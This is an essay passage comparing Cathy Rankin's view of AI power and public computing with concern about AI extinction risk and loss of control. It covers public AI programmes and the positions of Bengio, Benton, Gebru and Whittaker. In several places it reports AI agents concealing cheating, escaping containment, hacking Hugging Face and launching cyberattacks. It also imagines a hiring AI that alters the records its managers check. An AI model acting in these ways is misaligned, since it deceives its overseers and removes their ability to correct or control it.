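Rankin's remarks on present-day technology are mostly about how people can see and challenge what companies do. When her interviewer asked about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, she called that debate "in some ways" a smokescreen. She said the more serious problem was that algorithms show each person different information and reinforce existing inequalities, and that many people don't know this is happening. She wanted accurate and consistent information, equity, and transparency about the algorithms.

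In "Whitewashing Tech", Rankin sets out the changes she wants inside technology companies, and she accepts that they mean "some in power will lose it". She also wants the public to understand how AI distributes power. Her models are Ella Baker and Septima Clark, civil rights organizers who treated community education and literacy as the basis for social change. Her program at AI Now aimed to take the same approach to "power imbalances in AI".

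None of this is a policy proposal. Rankin doesn't say which algorithms a company should disclose, to whom, or what should happen if it refuses. In the essay, she doesn't call for a regulator, public ownership or a public utility for AI. One could reasonably infer from her history that she would welcome more public computing. The remedies she names would apply to both private companies and public agencies.

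### Public AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to pay for AI computing, mostly for researchers. In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics shared computing and data. The task force estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot, and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia contributed computing. By late 2025 the pilot had supported several hundred research projects.

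New York's Empire AI is organized more like MECC. Universities in the state share a computing center at the University at Buffalo. The project began with more than $400 million, including about $275 million from the state, and its first computer began operating in 2024.

Switzerland has produced a public model, Apertus. ETH Zurich and EPFL, both federal universities, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it on a public supercomputer and released it in September 2025. Anyone can download it, and its makers also published the training code and documented the data.

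The two American programs resemble early time-sharing at MIT more than at Dartmouth, because their main users are researchers. MECC, by contrast, tried to reach every child in the state. Apertus is open to everyone in principle, but its larger version, with 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), needs expensive hardware to run.

Private companies still control most of the infrastructure. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took just over 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power*, which Rankin did not help write, argues that this gives them power over the companies that develop AI. Cloud companies control the supply when computing is scarce, and they also benefit from lower costs and higher demand when models become more efficient. The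 AI Now Institute reported that Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue as of early 2025.

In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute also called the AI industry a bubble and saw no profitable uses for AI now or in the near future. The report's argument about concentration doesn't depend on that judgment, because successful AI companies need even more computing.

The report goes further than Rankin on policy. It calls for bans on the most harmful uses of AI, regulation from development to use, and stronger worker organizing. It also argues that subsidies for "public-interest AI" clearly benefit technology companies but may not benefit the public. MECC's history gives some support to that concern, because a public purchasing program helped make Apple the main supplier to American schools.

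### Would the model work for AI?

One reason for doubt is that the early networks were never purely public. PLATO had military funding, and Minnesota's first school terminal connected to Dartmouth with a $5,000 grant from General Electric's foundation. School boards around Minneapolis included employees of Univac, Control Data and Honeywell, so LaFrenz recalled that the question was usually "which company would be involved". Students and teachers still chose how to use the machines, but donors matter more when a program, such as a research pilot that relies on companies for part of its computing, cannot run without them.

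The personal computer provides the strongest historical evidence against her. LaFrenz remembered a whole school trying to share one teletype that nobody could move and that had no graphics. An Apple II cost a school about $1,000 and had color. By 1981, 85 percent of Minnesota's school districts used small computers and 75 percent used time-sharing. Small computers widened access in schools, even if they left users isolated. But MECC bought them in bulk, trained teachers and let schools copy its software. By 1979, Apple II owners could also exchange programs with its time-sharing system. Rankin is right that something was lost, but personal computers could work with public networks, so the hardware didn't make the loss inevitable.

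Cost is a more serious problem for AI than it was for school computing. MECC's first statewide machine cost about $7 million on a lease-purchase contract. Meta alone planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, and that is 25 times the six-year estimate for the National AI Research Resource. A public body can train a useful model for far less, as Switzerland did, but matching the leading companies would take far more money than any of these programs has. For the most advanced systems, regulation is therefore more realistic than public ownership. Greenberger similarly saw high capital costs as a reason to regulate a private monopoly.

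Public control also has its own risks. LaFrenz called MECC's original plan "very top down". In the mid-1970s, state bidding rules led MECC to choose a Univac computer that was $55,000 cheaper than Control Data's but designed for batch processing. Schools across Minnesota had unreliable service for most of a year while twenty Univac employees tried to fix it. The risks are greater with AI, because a government that runs a system may also use it for policing or surveillance, which Rankin counts among AI's present harms. MECC did answer to a board and to the legislature, and it replaced the Univac machine in 1977. But it both supplied computing and controlled other institutions' computing budgets, and people in Minnesota argued about whether one body should do both. A public AI program would face the same conflict if the agency that ran a model also judged whether it was safe and fair.

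## How does her stance differ from concern about long-term AI risk?

Rankin doesn't discuss human extinction or loss of human control over AI in her AI Now essay or her Columbia interview, and Computing Up's notes on her 2024 conversation mention neither subject. She may have addressed them in that conversation or elsewhere, but these sources don't justify listing her among the critics who call long-term AI risk a distraction. The omission from the essay and the interview is weak evidence of her views, since both predate ChatGPT by about two years.

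Her closest remark to the subject of long-term AI risk came when Overdue Conversations asked how her book fits into the debate about AI. She said AI is "not something that's futuristic or science fiction" but a set of technologies that already shape hiring and surveillance. The interviewer had asked about automation and jobs, so she was probably not criticizing people who worry about superintelligence. Her "smokescreen" remark in the same interview was about net neutrality.

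### The long-term case in 2026

"Long-term" has become misleading, because many people who worry about extinction or a permanent loss of control now expect the danger soon. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, or research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ali (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so his estimate concerns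 systems not yet built. It is a personal judgment, and there are no past extinctions of this kind from which to calculate a rate.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, explains the reasoning behind such estimates in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He writes that companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself. If they succeed, progress may become too fast to control, and within a couple of years people may live alongside AI agents smarter than anyone alive. Those agents may pursue goals that no human overseer shares, and people may be unable to limit what they do. "Humanity may not survive this transition," he writes. He argues that companies spend too little on safety because falling behind a rival would hurt them too much.

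Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose research helped make modern AI possible, addressed other researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026). He admits that he used to treat catastrophic risk as a remote problem that others would solve. He now blames motivated reasoning, because he wanted to continue work he loved. He asks safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies and writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that standard would rule out many powerful technologies, but his practical demand that companies slow down is easier to assess.

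### The same hiring system from both sides

Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and the system has learned from the company's past hiring, as Amazon's did. Over time the company also lets it interview candidates, send offers and read staff email, while managers check its work less and less. Rankin has not discussed such a system, so her column in this table is inferred from what she has said about hiring, data and technology companies.

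| | Rankin's premises | Long-term concern |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm matters | Women, Black people and others lose jobs, pay and power | People lose the ability to correct or stop the system |
| When it happens | Now, as it did before AI | When systems become more capable than their overseers, perhaps within years |
| Who or what causes it | Employers' past decisions and the norms of the people who build technology | The system's own goals, and competition that rushes its developers |
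| What counts as evidence | Archives, hiring records and the experience of rejected applicants | Trends in capability, safety tests and incidents involving today's agents |
| What remedy follows | Change the company, study the past and teach the public how AI distributes power | Prove that systems are safe before training and release, and slow down |

Someone with Benton's concerns would care about a hiring system because it could show, on a small scale, a failure that becomes dangerous in systems with far more ability and access. For instance, if the company rewarded the system for filling jobs quickly, the system might learn to alter the records that managers use to check it. Researchers call this misalignment, which means AI behavior that developers did not intend. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that agents in recent incidents coordinated toward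 goals nobody had specified.

The two outlooks differ most over cause. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the idea that models "went rogue". "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a WIRED interview quoted by Moskovitz (2026). After a collapse, she said, people ask who built such a flimsy bridge. Her view is close to Rankin's premise that technology reflects the people and institutions behind it. But a bridge doesn't hide its cracks from an inspector, whereas Bengio said in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that AI agents had altered their answers to conceal cheating. The builder is still responsible, but anyone inspecting such a system also needs to understand how it behaves when unobserved.

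Rankin's approach has stronger evidence behind it because it deals with harms that have already happened, often to identifiable people. Those concerned about long-term risk have to reason from small failures to a much larger one, though they have more evidence than they used to. Bengio told Transformer, in *The ball is in policymakers' hands*, that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and he later described to the Security Council how agents escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. Benton cites hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents are good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of agents, but weaker evidence that people would be unable to regain it, which the extinction argument also requires.

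Neither remedy would solve the other problem, so a company using a hiring system would have to check for both. The system could obey the employer perfectly and still discriminate if the employer's preferences are discriminatory. It could also treat every group of applicants equally while deceiving the managers who supervise it.

### How much can history tell us about AI?

People who worry about long-term risk often say that it has no precedent. Benton writes of an "unprecedented level of risk", and Bengio told the Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat". They argue that people could usually notice and fix earlier machines' mistakes. Tom Kurtz, for example, could correct his punched cards and try again. That doesn't work if a system can resist correction, or if the first serious mistake is permanent. Humanity's survival so far doesn't prove that the risk is low, since nobody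 would survive an extinction to look back on it.

Rankin argues from precedent that technology neither creates nor destroys jobs. She told Overdue Conversations that people have made both claims "for hundreds of years". Someone in Benton's position could answer that earlier machines always left work that only people could do, but that an AI system more capable than any person might not. In that case, a pattern that held for centuries would be little help in predicting the next decade.

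A historian can reply that even a new system is run by familiar kinds of organizations. This reply is an inference from Rankin's premise that technology is "not something apart from the societies in which it's created and operated". The hiring system would still have an owner, a budget, a source of data and people whose complaints count for less than others'. Rankin also thinks Steve Jobs made people forget earlier shared computing, which gives her a reason to be suspicious when a company calls its product unprecedented.

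The reply helps predict who will profit from AI and whose objections companies will ignore, but an engineer can't use it to judge whether a method for controlling a superhuman system will work. Rankin herself is cautious about speculating and about likening time-sharing to the cloud. By that standard, the school networks of the 1970s can't be used to forecast advanced AI.

Bengio still draws some lessons from history. In his October statement, he recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wants guardrails for AI similar to nuclear arms controls. He therefore treats the politics as familiar even though he sees the machines as new, which is close to the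 historian's reply. His analogy also has weaknesses. Governments owned the bomb, while private companies are building AI. And because the 1946 plan failed, it is better evidence of how races defeat agreements than of how to reach one.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Around 2023, Timnit Gebru told the podcast Reimagining the Internet that claims of impending human extinction had distracted legislators from labor exploitation, data theft and transparency. She thought companies benefited because legislators would discuss a new body for existential risks when agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission already knew how to regulate corporations, and because talk of AI's enormous power would make customers want to buy the product.

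She still held this view in October 2026, when she spoke to Democracy Now! for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She called the extinction claims overblown and said "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. She said executives promote "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that they won't be liable under existing laws.

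The charge has some support. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that two days before the interview, President Trump and leading technology executives had signed safety standards that were only voluntary. But the charge fits the executives better than it fits everyone who fears extinction. Benton gave up his job at one of the companies, and Bengio wants governments to license their systems. Unreliable systems can also be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreliable in that they acted against instructions, yet they were capable enough to hack a company.

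Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote *Discriminating Systems*, makes a moral argument for acting on AI's present harms. In a passage Belshaw reposted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to the others doesn't matter until then. Her argument works against anyone who would postpone action on present harms, but it doesn't show that the larger threat is unreal, and people who are badly off now would die in an extinction too. Whittaker's work and Rankin's both came out of AI Now, but that isn't evidence that Rankin agrees with her.

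Researchers can partly test whether worrying about long-term AI risk makes people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Hoes's summary, which puts the number of participants at 10,800. That post also points out that Hoes dismissively called the long-term risk "sci-fi doom", so she was probably not looking for a result that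 would help the people who worry about it.

This is good evidence of how the public reacts to headlines. It does not directly test Gebru's claim about how legislators spend their time, because legislators have a limited number of hearings, while voters can worry about two things at once. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

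Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They report that message tests on 1,063 respondents support this. The paper was published that November, before Coxon's resignation drew so much attention to extinction, and it is too early to know whether that attention will last. If the paper's argument is right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about hiring systems as well.

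### Where the two outlooks agree

Bengio combines the two concerns. He told the Security Council about three global threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Rankin says her program at AI Now aimed to show how AI technologies "concentrate power". Bengio also rejects the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, telling the Council that "the race is not a law of nature". Rankin likewise treats access to computing as something institutions decide.

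Rankin and Bengio also both distrust what companies report about themselves, Rankin on diversity and Bengio on safety. Bengio wants developers to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training or deploying it, to report every security incident and to carry liability insurance. Benton's new employer, METR, evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Bengio and Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for such a regulator. Their letter also asked for AI breaches to be made public. Gebru would rather enforce existing laws, but she and Bengio both want companies to pay for the damage they cause.

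The agreement could break down over what counts as an incident. Bengio wants a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. If the definition covered only security failures and loss of control, the company in the example would have to report a hiring system that tampered with its records, but not one that rejected qualified women for years. Rankin's premises imply that the company should report both.
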